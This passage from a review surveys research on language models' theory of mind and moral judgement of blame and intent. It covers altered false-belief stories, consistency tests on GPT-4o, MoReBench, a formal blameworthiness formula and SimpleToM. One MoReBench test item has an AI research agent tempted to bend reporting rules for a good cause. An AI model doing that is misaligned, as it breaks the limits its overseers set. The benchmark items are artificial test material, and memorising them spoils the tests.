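| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The near-perfect correlations in the first column were easy to achieve. The average human rating of every original scenario was either below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a model only had to sort good acts from bad ones. The reworded scenarios are harder to put in order because their averages were between −1.87 and 3.01, with many close to zero. The correlations would therefore probably have fallen somewhat even for a model that understood every sentence. The last column is better evidence because it compares each rater's responses to the two wordings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed by less than a fifth as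 much as people's did.

Two of the changes affected only what the person was trying to do. People gave −2.94 to someone who cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, and 0.48 to someone who does it to *shave* him. GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. People also thought well of someone who finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its owner (3.36), but not of someone who tries to locate its key (−0.47). GPT-4o-mini rated the second person slightly higher. These are only two scenarios and one small model, but its ratings seem not to have depended on the person's purpose in either.

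The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker. Their ratings of the two wordings correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people, but neither model's difference from people was significant after correction for multiple tests. A further analysis did find that the new wording affected the models' ratings differently from people's. Centaur was no closer to people than the Llama model it came from, so training on millions of human answers had not taught it to handle these changes.

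Several of the new scenarios are very odd. In one, someone shuts a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and in another someone offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. People disagreed more about the new scenarios than about most of the originals, so an average near zero may hide strong opinions on both sides. The follow-up by Dillion, Liu and colleagues found much closer agreement between models and people on its own new scenarios. Better models cannot fully explain this, because both studies tested GPT-3.5. A more important reason is probably that Schröder and colleagues deliberately kept the wording similar while changing the meaning. Neither study shows how the strongest models of 2026 would rate the 30 reworded scenarios.

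### Altered false-belief stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had already used the same strategy on beliefs. He was responding to the first version of Kosinski's study, in which GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the "chocolate" label on a bag of popcorn. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn and the label should not mislead her. When completing the sentence about what she believed, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent and "popcorn" a probability of zero.

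GPT-3.5 did better on a different question about the same story. When the sentence described Sam as delighted to find the bag because she loved eating what was in it, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58 per cent and "chocolate" 36 per cent. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but he traced it to an extra space in his prompt, which had made "chocolate" the likelier word.

GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the label when she could not read, when a trusted friend had told her to ignore it, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. This last story has the same structure as the one in which Grace writes her own "sugar" label. In the stories about a moved cat, GPT-3.5 predicted that even the man who had moved the cat would think it was in its old place.

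Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorised the small products, rather than credit it with having learned 99 per cent of multiplication. The argument is good when a failure shows how the machine got its answers, but it needs some care, because people who can multiply also make mistakes with large numbers.

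Models newer than GPT-3.5 do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's alterations, so that models could not have seen them in training. A version of Claude that reasons before answering got full marks on all ten stories for five of the alterations, including the transparent container with a misleading label. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini solved most of these ten. Claude did less well with its reasoning switched off.

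The other two alterations were much harder. In these stories someone moves an object while its owner is away, but the containers are transparent, or the object sits on top of them where anyone can see it. Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini failed all four stories, and GPT-5 got only half marks on two of them. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. This is the kind of error to expect if Ullman's argument is right, since the answer fits the usual plot rather than what Adu can see.

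de Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the models have trouble picturing the scene. Their stories do not settle the matter, and they report no human scores on them. Adu might also walk straight to the chest before looking round, in which case Claude's answer would be right.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that suggest a more general tendency. In a reworded version of a standard test, OpenAI's o1-preview answered every question about false beliefs correctly but only 36 per cent of those about true beliefs. o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, scored 99.5 per cent on false beliefs and 28.5 per cent on true ones. We would expect this pattern from a model that treats characters in such stories as always mistaken. If it did the same when judging people, it would excuse those who knew exactly what they were doing. GPT-4o showed the opposite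 pattern, scoring 38.5 per cent on false beliefs and 80.5 per cent on true ones.

GPT-5 did almost perfectly in a newer experiment on false beliefs, published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave a probability of about 100 per cent to the container where the character should expect the object, and none to the one where it was. People find this difficult because their knowledge of the true location influences their answers, so GPT-5 was not just copying human errors. However, the expected container was the same in every condition, so a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would have done just as well.

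### Whether a model's answers fit one causal model

A model's consistency across its answers may matter more than whether any one answer is right. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a theory of mind as literally a theory, a single set of principles about how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions. Someone with such a theory can use it both to predict what a person will do and to infer why they did it. Blame often requires inferring why, as when we know that Grace served the powder and have to work out what she believed and wanted.

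The theory of mind need not be the human one, so the test avoids the unsettled question of how people attribute mental states. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), contrasts "social mimicry", which gives human-looking answers without an underlying theory, with an alien theory of mind, whose answers may look wrong to us but are consistent with each other.

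The prompts in the first experiment describe Jason, who is standing beside a closed box about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Each prompt states what Jason believes is in each container, which fruit he likes and what is actually inside, which he cannot see. GPT-4o then predicts which container he will open. Nine possible pairs of beliefs, three possible preferences and nine combinations of actual contents give 243 prompts.

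Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple rule for how a rational person would act. Under this rule, Jason crosses the room to the basket only if he expects to find something he likes there and nothing he likes in the nearer box, which is true in 36 of the 243 cases. GPT-4o agreed with the rule 87 per cent of the time, but always predicting that Jason would choose the box would match the rule 85 per cent of the time without using any information about his beliefs or desires.

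A second figure is more favourable to GPT-4o, which agreed with the rule of always choosing the box only 74 per cent of the time. Together, the percentages imply that it chose the basket across the room in 63 cases, including 34 of the 36 in which Jason should go there and 29 in which he shouldn't. Although it chose the basket too often, it could hardly have found 34 of the 36 without using his beliefs and desires.

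The second experiment has the same structure, but a man chooses between two films at a festival. One starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, so the drawback is waiting rather than walking. GPT-4o's agreement with the rational rule fell to 60 per cent. By the same arithmetic, it chose the later film in all 36 cases where the rule favours it, and in 97 others. It seems to have given the wait little weight, which is defensible at a film festival. In the 2025 version, the prompts also asked slightly different questions, namely which container the man *would* choose and which film he *should* choose. The drop is therefore weak evidence against a causal model.

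The results on inferring mental states from actions are harder to excuse. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs in the fruit problems correlated at 0.78 with its inferences in the matching film problems, but for desires the correlation was only 0.18. Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether its inferences fitted its own predictions. By Bayes' rule,

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m),

where a is the action, m the mental state to infer and n whatever else the prompt states about the person's mind. GPT-4o's predictions determine how likely each action is, given a state of mind, so they also determine what it should infer when it sees the action.

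In the fruit problems, GPT-4o's actual inferences did not correlate positively with the ones its predictions implied. In the film problems, the correlations in the 2025 version were 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 when GPT-4o had to infer both together. A more lenient test, which random guesses would pass about half the time, put the inferred mental state back into the prediction task to see whether GPT-4o would predict the action it had just explained. It did so in 56 to 78 per cent of fruit problems and 81 to 89 per cent of film problems, depending on what it had to infer.

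GPT-4o could predict fairly well what Jason would do given his state of mind, but its explanations of his actions often did not fit those predictions. This mismatch would matter most when a judge has only the act as evidence.

These results come from one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but have not shown this, and their method works only on models whose token probabilities are available. GPT-4o also had to answer in a fixed format, without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues do not report how consistent people would be on the same 243 prompts and their inverses.

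### The reply that people use shortcuts too

Defenders of the models can argue that failing the altered false-belief stories that Strachan and colleagues used doesn't show a lack of theory of mind, because people also failed half of them. People may also judge many everyday cases from surface cues, and reason about someone's mind only when those cues are not enough.

An altered story may also test something other than beliefs, as Kosinski's point about transparency suggests. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models did significantly better when the story spelled out inferences that people make without being told. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes work that attributes many of the errors to misunderstanding the physical situation rather than beliefs.

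Hu, Sosa and Ullman explain that wording can also mislead because readers assume a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story mentions that Sam reads the label, readers may infer that she relies on it, although someone watching the scene would pay no attention to the label.

A prompt can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. In one of the stories by de Haan and colleagues, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the experimenters asked "Why?", it changed its answer to toys, since Jake had put them there himself. de Haan and colleagues conclude that models could often solve these problems already, and that reasoning mainly helps them find the right answer more reliably.

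The reply refutes the claim that failures on altered stories show a complete lack of theory of mind. A model that corrects itself after one neutral question already had the information it needed, and models have improved substantially since GPT-3.5. "Training away" probably does not explain success on newly written stories, although a model might have learned the general pattern of Ullman's published alterations.

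It is a much weaker answer to the rewording study. People noticed the difference between rightfully and wrongfully convicted prisoners and changed their ratings by about four points, so human fallibility cannot excuse a model that did not. Hidden ability also does little for someone who relies on a model's verdict, because a wrong first answer does harm if nobody asks a second question. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend simple tests with few extra demands to find out what a model can do, but they accept that the strictest adversarial tests may be appropriate for products that could hurt people.

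Ullman also considered what to conclude if later models passed his tests. He argues that we can ignore a recording that says "have a nice day", although it would be rude to ignore a person who said it, because we know how the recording produces the words. In the same way, we can accept that false-belief tests work for children and still doubt a model that passes them. This is reasonable when we know the process, but we know much less about how a language model produces its answers than about how a recording does. Without that knowledge, sceptics can use Ullman's argument to dismiss any success, much as their opponents can use Kosinski's to dismiss any failure.

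The consistency test is more useful here because its result could count against either side. If a current model's predictions and explanations were consistent with each other in both the fruit and the film problems, and stayed the same when the wording changed, it would be hard to maintain that the model was only matching words to verdicts.

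## The view that agreement with people is the wrong test

Several philosophers and computer scientists would assess a language model's moral verdict by the reasons for it, whether or not most people share it. They think optimists and sceptics about the models are both wrong to compare a model's ratings with people's and count any gap against the model. People disagree about how much blame Grace deserves for an accident, and her friend's death may distort their view of what she intended.

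In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare moral judgement with mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would not be good at mathematics, because it would repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Kilov and colleagues think that a program which only predicts people's moral verdicts is not good at ethics either.

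In mathematics, however, a proof can show that most people are wrong. Ethics has no procedure as widely accepted as proof, so anyone who rejects people's judgements as the standard has to explain what makes a reason good.

Haas and colleagues draw a related distinction, between moral performance and moral competence, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). According to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, the *Nature* paper argues that current tests show at most performance, which means giving acceptable answers. Competence is a stronger property that would justify deeper trust in a model's moral reasoning. Suppose two models both excuse Grace, one because she had no reason to doubt the label and the other because the word "sugar" appears in the story. They perform equally well on this story, but only the first model's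 reason would also apply to a mislabelled medicine bottle.

The distinction resembles the one that Hu, Sosa and Ullman draw between matching people's behaviour and matching their computation. But a model could be competent without using the human procedure, as long as it reached its verdict for good reasons.

### Why people's verdicts make a poor answer key

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, base their case on what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that reasonable people can reasonably disagree. They think such disagreement is possible on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. For example, sensible people could disagree about whether Grace, a visitor to a chemical factory, should check a container labelled "sugar" before using it. They would then blame her to different degrees without any of them being mistaken.

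Experimenters usually average the ratings when raters disagree. If half the raters give Grace 1 and the other half give her 4, the average is 2.5, a rating that nobody gave. Majority voting has a different problem, which Snoswell and colleagues take from social choice theory. A group's combined judgements can contradict each other even when every member is consistent. In this invented example, three people judge the accidental poisoning.

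| | Grace should have checked the powder | Anyone who should have checked, and didn't, is to blame | Grace is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second judge** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third judge** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained to match the majority on every question would end up with a position that none of the three judges holds.

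Most researchers in the field still use an answer key of this kind. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared these with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts. Only 27 evaluated the quality of the model's reasoning, and 10 considered whether a verdict was within reasonable bounds.

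They propose that we ask of models what we ask of each other in a society with many moral outlooks, namely that they be reasonable. They give four marks of a reasonable agent:

- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
- It can justify them with adequate reasons.
- It treats morally similar situations alike.
- Its mistakes are reasonable ones.

Other people can cooperate with such an agent because they can predict which reasons it will act on and take precautions against its errors. On this standard, a model could give Grace a blame rating of either 1 or 2 for the accident. But if it excused her because she had no reason to doubt the label, it would have to excuse a nurse who trusted a mislabelled drip as well. Its stated reason would also have to be the real basis of its verdict, because otherwise we couldn't use that reason to predict what it will do next time. None of the 69 papers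 tested this.

GPT-5's ratings typically differ from the American average by about one point on a scale eight points long. By Snoswell and colleagues' standard, that difference would not in itself be a fault. GPT-4o-mini's failure to distinguish rightfully from wrongfully convicted prisoners would still be a fault, because no plausible moral outlook treats the two campaigns as equivalent.

Human verdicts still matter, because someone has to decide what range of answers is acceptable, and the judgements of thoughtful people are the obvious place to look. Snoswell and colleagues themselves allow that extreme cases may have a right answer, so a model that blamed an innocent Grace more than a deliberate poisoner would presumably fail. Their argument is therefore stronger against scoring models by how closely they match an average than against using human judgements to identify clearly unacceptable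 verdicts.

### A stricter standard for intent

Even if there is no single correct amount of blame for Grace, there is presumably a fact about whether she meant to kill her friend. People's answers to that question can be biased, as when they call a side effect intentional because it was harmful. Street tentatively suggests that we may want to hold models to "a more objective standard" of theory of mind as they take on more responsibility. A model that met this standard would judge what a person intended without being influenced by how bad the outcome was. She also recommends experiments to test whether moral context biases models in this way.

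The standard is easy to test without human ratings. An experimenter can write two stories that give the same evidence about the agent's mind but differ in whether the side effect is harmful or helpful, then check whether the model attributes the same intention in both.

It is less clear which kind of intention the model should attribute, because the law recognises several. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a hierarchy in criminal law. Direct intent is at the top, where the person acts in order to bring the result about. Oblique intent is below it, where the result is a side effect that the person knows is virtually certain. If someone blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance, the passengers' deaths are not the purpose, but a court can still treat them as intended. Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, comes next, followed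 by negligence.

People who call a harmful side effect intentional may therefore be using something like oblique intent. This doesn't fully defend them, since they would then also have to call a helpful side effect intentional when the agent was equally sure of it, and they generally don't.

Lawyers also use the word "objective" differently from Street. For them, an objective test asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a subjective test asks what the accused actually foresaw. Ashton reports that the House of Lords applied an objective test to intention in *DPP v Smith*. The law soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Street's proposal is closer to the subjective test, since she wants an unbiased finding about what was in the agent's mind.

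A court may still use the facts of the case as evidence of what a defendant foresaw. The more obvious a consequence was, the harder it is to believe someone who denies having foreseen it. But that inference depends on how likely the harm was beforehand, not on how bad it turned out to be.

### Grading the reasons

Kilov and colleagues assess a model's reasons directly by dividing moral judgement into five tasks. The model has to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why each matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help.

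In their first experiment, six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, answered questions about 12 scenarios taken from published work. For comparison, the researchers chose the best of four to six answers from ordinary people for each scenario. Another 590 people read pairs of answers and said which was better at each task. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its largest advantage was in picking out relevant features, where the statistical estimate implies raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

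The second experiment used new scenarios in which the relevant features were scattered among irrelevant details. Several models were now significantly worse than people at finding them. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual short scenarios may greatly overstate models' ability, because their writers have already picked out what matters. Snoswell and colleagues compare using such scenarios to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. By their count, only one of the 69 papers tested whether models could find the relevant details in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether models could recognise when they needed more information.

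The Grace stories are an extreme case of such packaging. They state her belief explicitly and contain almost nothing else. Someone investigating a real poisoning would first have to realise that the label mattered and then find out whether she had read it.

Kilov and colleagues still relied on ordinary people to decide whose reasons were better, and fluent writing may have impressed those people more than it should have. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas in *MoReBench*. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for instance about whether to force down an unappetising meal a friend has cooked. In others an AI system has to act by itself; for instance, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

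Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 for a critically detrimental feature to +3 for a critically important one. A second expert reviewed each set. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones gets full marks.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. They had another model, GPT-oss-120b, decide whether the reasoning that each model wrote before its final answer satisfied each criterion. The table gives the percentage of criteria satisfied.

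| What the criteria assess | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 to 69.1 |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 to 71.0 |
| Explaining how the considerations bear on each other | 47.9 | 26.9 to 65.1 |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1 | 27.0 to 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 72.0 to 85.5 |

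The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at anything else, which Chiu and colleagues attribute to developers' emphasis on safety. Their average score was lowest for relating the considerations to each other and making trade-offs between them, which is the skill needed to weigh an innocent belief against a death. But the dilemmas are about what to do, not how much to blame someone, so the scores are only indirect evidence about blame.

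The scores were almost unrelated to results on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning. Larger models did not reliably score higher than smaller ones from the same developer, and in several families the smallest model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models satisfy more criteria because they have to write out steps that large models can take without writing them down. If so, the test partly measures how much a model writes. For closed models such as GPT-5, the text available for grading was typically only a summary of the reasoning.

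Zhu and Lazar think that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. Seth Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*, so he shares the aim of grading reasons. The experts wrote checklists, while the models wrote free-form answers that were marked against them. An answer can be good without mentioning everything on a list, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too.

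On a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' points, after weighting. The same models' free-form answers scored only 68 to 72 per cent. In 100 dilemmas chosen because the experts' lists seemed to contain the most points unique to them, 11 models produced 5,748 points that the experts had not listed and missed 2,542 that they had.

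Nearly half of the models' additional points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the answer, such as presenting both sides fairly. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration. For consequences, harms and benefits, 878 points were found only by models and 917 only by experts.

Zhu and Lazar also examined the wording of the criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 classified many of the experts' criteria as too specific. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44 per cent of them, the average score of 13 models' free-form answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Overly specific wording therefore probably caused part of the original shortfall.

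These results are good evidence that models can list the considerations that bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they reason well about them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, covered 86 per cent of the experts' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the rewritten criteria, the even smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, against 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Either the written analysis of a tidy dilemma is easy, or the revised test is too lenient to distinguish weak reasoning from strong.

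Models also did much of the judging. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were unique to each side, and its own checklists had the most favourable ratio of the 11. That may be a coincidence, but human judges need to check it. Zhu and Lazar accept that marking by checklist cannot establish whether a recommendation follows logically from the considerations before it.

They also note that without human answers to the same task, nobody can say whether a score of 60 per cent is worse than a person would get. Chiu and colleagues report a small comparison of this kind, in which they asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas. It scored 0.53 on average, where 1 is full marks, and equally careful reasoning for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55. The similar scores suggest that the criteria do not favour one verdict over another, as a test of reasons requires.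 Both scores are also low enough to suggest that specialists trying to reason well still leave out much of what other specialists consider important.

Expert criteria thus avoid an official verdict, but they still depend on people agreeing about which reasons matter. Societies differ in how much weight they give to intent, and more than half of the experts lived in the United States, with most of the rest in other English-speaking countries. These grading exercises also can't show that a model gave its verdict because of the reasons it wrote down.

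### Computing blame from beliefs and goals

An older approach avoids that last problem by calculating the verdict from the reasons. Before language models could discuss ethics, many researchers expected that a machine could make moral judgements only if someone programmed a moral theory into it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, supply some of the definitions such a program would need.

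The definitions start with a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how some variables affect others. In the Grace story, one variable represents what Grace does, another whether the powder is poison, and a third whether her friend dies. Under one equation, the friend dies if Grace serves the powder and it is poison. Grace does not know which situation she is in, so the definitions also need a probability for each possible situation and a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much she wants it.

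Let *a* be the act she performs, *a′* an alternative open to her, and φ the harm. Write P(φ if *a*) for the probability, judged before she acts, that φ will result if she does *a*. The first quantity is the increase in the probability of harm:

δ(*a*, *a′*, φ) = max(0, P(φ if *a*) − P(φ if *a′*)).

If the alternative would have been at least as dangerous, δ is zero. The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is then

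db(*a*, *a′*, φ) = δ(*a*, *a′*, φ) × [N − max(0, c(*a′*) − c(*a*))] / N.

Here c(*a*) and c(*a′*) are the expected costs of the two acts to the agent, which can include effort, time, danger and distress. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and whoever applies the formula chooses it. The larger N is, the less the cost of the alternative reduces the blame. If there are several alternatives, the final degree of blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any of them.

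The reduction for cost deals with cases such as that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him much.

In an example with invented numbers, poison always kills, and Grace's only alternative to using the powder is to fetch a sealed packet of sugar, which removes the risk but costs her 1 more. With N set to 10, this extra cost reduces her blameworthiness by a tenth.

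| Probability that the powder is poison | Calculation | Blameworthiness for the death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, because Grace trusts the "sugar" label | 0.02 × 9/10 | 0.018 |
| 0.95, because Grace believes the "toxic" label | 0.95 × 9/10 | 0.855 |
| 0.4, because a careful visitor would have had doubts | 0.4 × 9/10 | 0.36 |

The last row shows how the formula can represent negligence. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would replace the person's own probabilities with the ones they should have had. If Grace thought the chance of poison was 0.02 but a careful person would have put it at 0.4, her blameworthiness rises from 0.018 to 0.36.

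The formula does not include the actual outcome. Grace gets 0.018 for trusting a "sugar" label whether her friend dies or enjoys the coffee, and 0.855 for serving what she thinks is poison even if it turns out to be sugar. The formula therefore gives attempted harm a much higher score than accidental harm, as people do, but it does not account for moral luck. Outcomes matter elsewhere in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's theory, where moral responsibility requires actual causation as well as blameworthiness and intention, so Grace cannot be responsible for a death that did not happen.

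Intention has a separate definition. The idea is that a person acts in order to affect some outcome if she would have had no reason to prefer that act once the outcome was settled anyway. Let *O* be a set of outcome variables, and let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of the act, which is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability and then added up. The agent intends to affect the variables in *O* if *O* is, or is part of, a set *O′* for which

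EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed as *a* would have left it),

and no smaller set contained in *O′* satisfies the same condition. The maximum is over a reference set of alternatives, such as doing nothing or doing what others expect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with Louis, who plants a bomb at a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance. Sibella is also at the table. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, who is indifferent to Sibella's. If we ignore the risk of jail and assume that the bomb works, planting it is worth 100 and not planting it is worth 0. If we fix Rufus's death, so that he dies whatever Louis does, not planting the bomb is also worth 100. This satisfies the condition, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If we fix only Sibella's death, not planting the bomb is still worth 0, so Louis does not intend to affect whether she dies. He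 is still blameworthy for her death because the bomb made it more likely.

In the same way, a murderous Grace would have no reason to serve the powder if her friend were going to die anyway, while an innocent Grace would still want to sweeten the coffee. The definition also distinguishes an attempt to affect an outcome from the result of the attempt. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong.

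This definition would meet Street's stricter standard, because it classifies a side effect as unintended if the agent is indifferent to it, whether the effect is good or bad. But it is narrower than the criminal law's, under which a court could find that Louis intended Sibella's death if he knew it was virtually certain.

Blameworthiness and intention need to stay separate for another reason. Ashton discusses an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss, but hits his target. If his chance of hitting was one in a hundred, the formula makes his blameworthiness for the death at most 0.01, less than that of the innocent Grace. The law nevertheless treats the killing as directly intended, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. A program that reported only the degree of blameworthiness would give a badly wrong result in this case.

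### Who supplies the numbers

The formula's results depend largely on the inputs someone chooses. If N is 2 instead of 10, the blameworthiness of the Grace who believes she is serving poison falls from 0.855 to 0.475. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the size of the reduction for cost is "somewhat subjective" and that which costs to count depends partly on the person building the model. It also seems odd that a would-be poisoner should be blamed any less because fetching real sugar was inconvenient.

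The choice of probability matters even more. Replacing Grace's own estimate of 0.02 with the careful person's 0.4 multiplies her blameworthiness by 20, and the formula does not determine which to use. People who disagree about whether she should have checked the powder will put in different numbers. The calculation makes it easier to see where they disagree, but does not settle the matter.

A second objection is that human blame does respond to outcomes. Young and Saxe's participants blamed accidental harm more than a neutral act, although the agent's belief was equally innocent in both. Someone who rejects agreement as the test can reply that people are wrong to let luck influence their blame, and that the formula corrects this error.

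It is harder to defend Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner with that reply, because they use common intuitions to test their own definitions. They consider fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. If each fisherman justifiably believes that nearly all the others will overfish, his own restraint would probably make no difference, so he is only slightly blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest that the group should also bear blame, which then has to be divided among its members. If a clash with intuition is a reason to add to the theory here, the intuition that a death makes things worse for Grace also needs an answer.

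A language model could in principle read a story and supply the alternatives, probabilities and costs, leaving the arithmetic to an ordinary program. Some of the evidence is encouraging. GPT-4 was reliable on the faux pas stories once Strachan and colleagues asked it which answer was more likely, which is the kind of judgement the formula needs. Kilov and colleagues asked six models to give each morally relevant feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. The models always did so, and raters significantly preferred the weightings from three of them to those in the human answers.

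But an estimate in the right format may still be inaccurate. Applying the definition of intention requires knowing the agent's goals, and GPT-4o's inferences about what people wanted were barely consistent between the fruit and film problems that Muchovej and colleagues set. Newer models may do better. The estimates would also need testing for consistency, because a small error in estimating the probability that an agent assigned to an outcome directly affects the verdict.

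Outcomes could also affect the result through the estimates. If a model that knows about the death puts Grace's belief in poison at 0.1 instead of 0.02, her blameworthiness rises from 0.018 to 0.09, although the formula ignores the death. A simple precaution is to remove the ending of the story before asking for the probabilities. A model can work from a version that stops when Grace picks up the spoon, whereas a person who has heard that the friend died cannot easily forget it.

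The arithmetic would guarantee that the final figure followed from the stated inputs, which partly provides what Snoswell and colleagues want from a justification, but the model might still lack good grounds for those inputs. Where reasonable people disagree about the inputs, it would be more honest to report a range than a single figure. If a careful visitor might have put the chance of poison anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, Grace's blameworthiness for negligence lies between 0.09 and 0.36.

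## Whether a model uses a belief it has recognised

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's proposed formula for blame has to use Grace's belief, because her belief is one of its inputs. A language model that gives a verdict directly does not have to use it. When asked, the model may answer that Grace did not know about the poison, but then assign her as much blame as if she had known. This would be a gap between explicit and applied theory of mind.

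### Three questions about mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for this gap with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions, each with two possible answers:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? The correct answer is no.
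- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay.
- Mary pays for the crisps. Was that reasonable? It was.

The first question tests explicit theory of mind. The other two test applied theory of mind, because neither mentions what Mary knows. To see that paying was reasonable, a reader has to realise that Mary can't see into the closed can, so she doesn't know about the mould and has no reason to leave the crisps on the shelf.

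The Grace stories state what Grace believes, but Gu and colleagues left words such as "sees", "notices" and "believes" out of theirs, so a model could not succeed by linking a phrase like "she thought it was sugar" to a lenient verdict. Their stories cover ten kinds of situation in which one person lacks a fact that the reader has, including hidden faults in second-hand goods, false "organic" labels and cheating in an exam on another floor. GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude models wrote 3,600 candidate stories. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three annotators agreed that the character was unlikely to notice the hidden fact, and that one of the two possible actions made sense only if the character knew it and the other only if the character did not.

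They put the questions to 21 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them.

| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |

All three models nearly always recognised that the character was unaware, but they did much worse when they had to use that fact. DeepSeek-R1 had the best judgement score of the 21 models tested, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 was the newest. Developers have released several stronger models since then, so the scores cannot show whether the best models of late 2026 still have this gap between recognising a belief and using it.

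Newer models did not always score higher. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 84.1 per cent on behaviour and 59.5 on judgement, well above GPT-5. The full o1 model, released three months after the preview, scored only 58.8 and 32.5, and raising its reasoning effort added about one point to each score.

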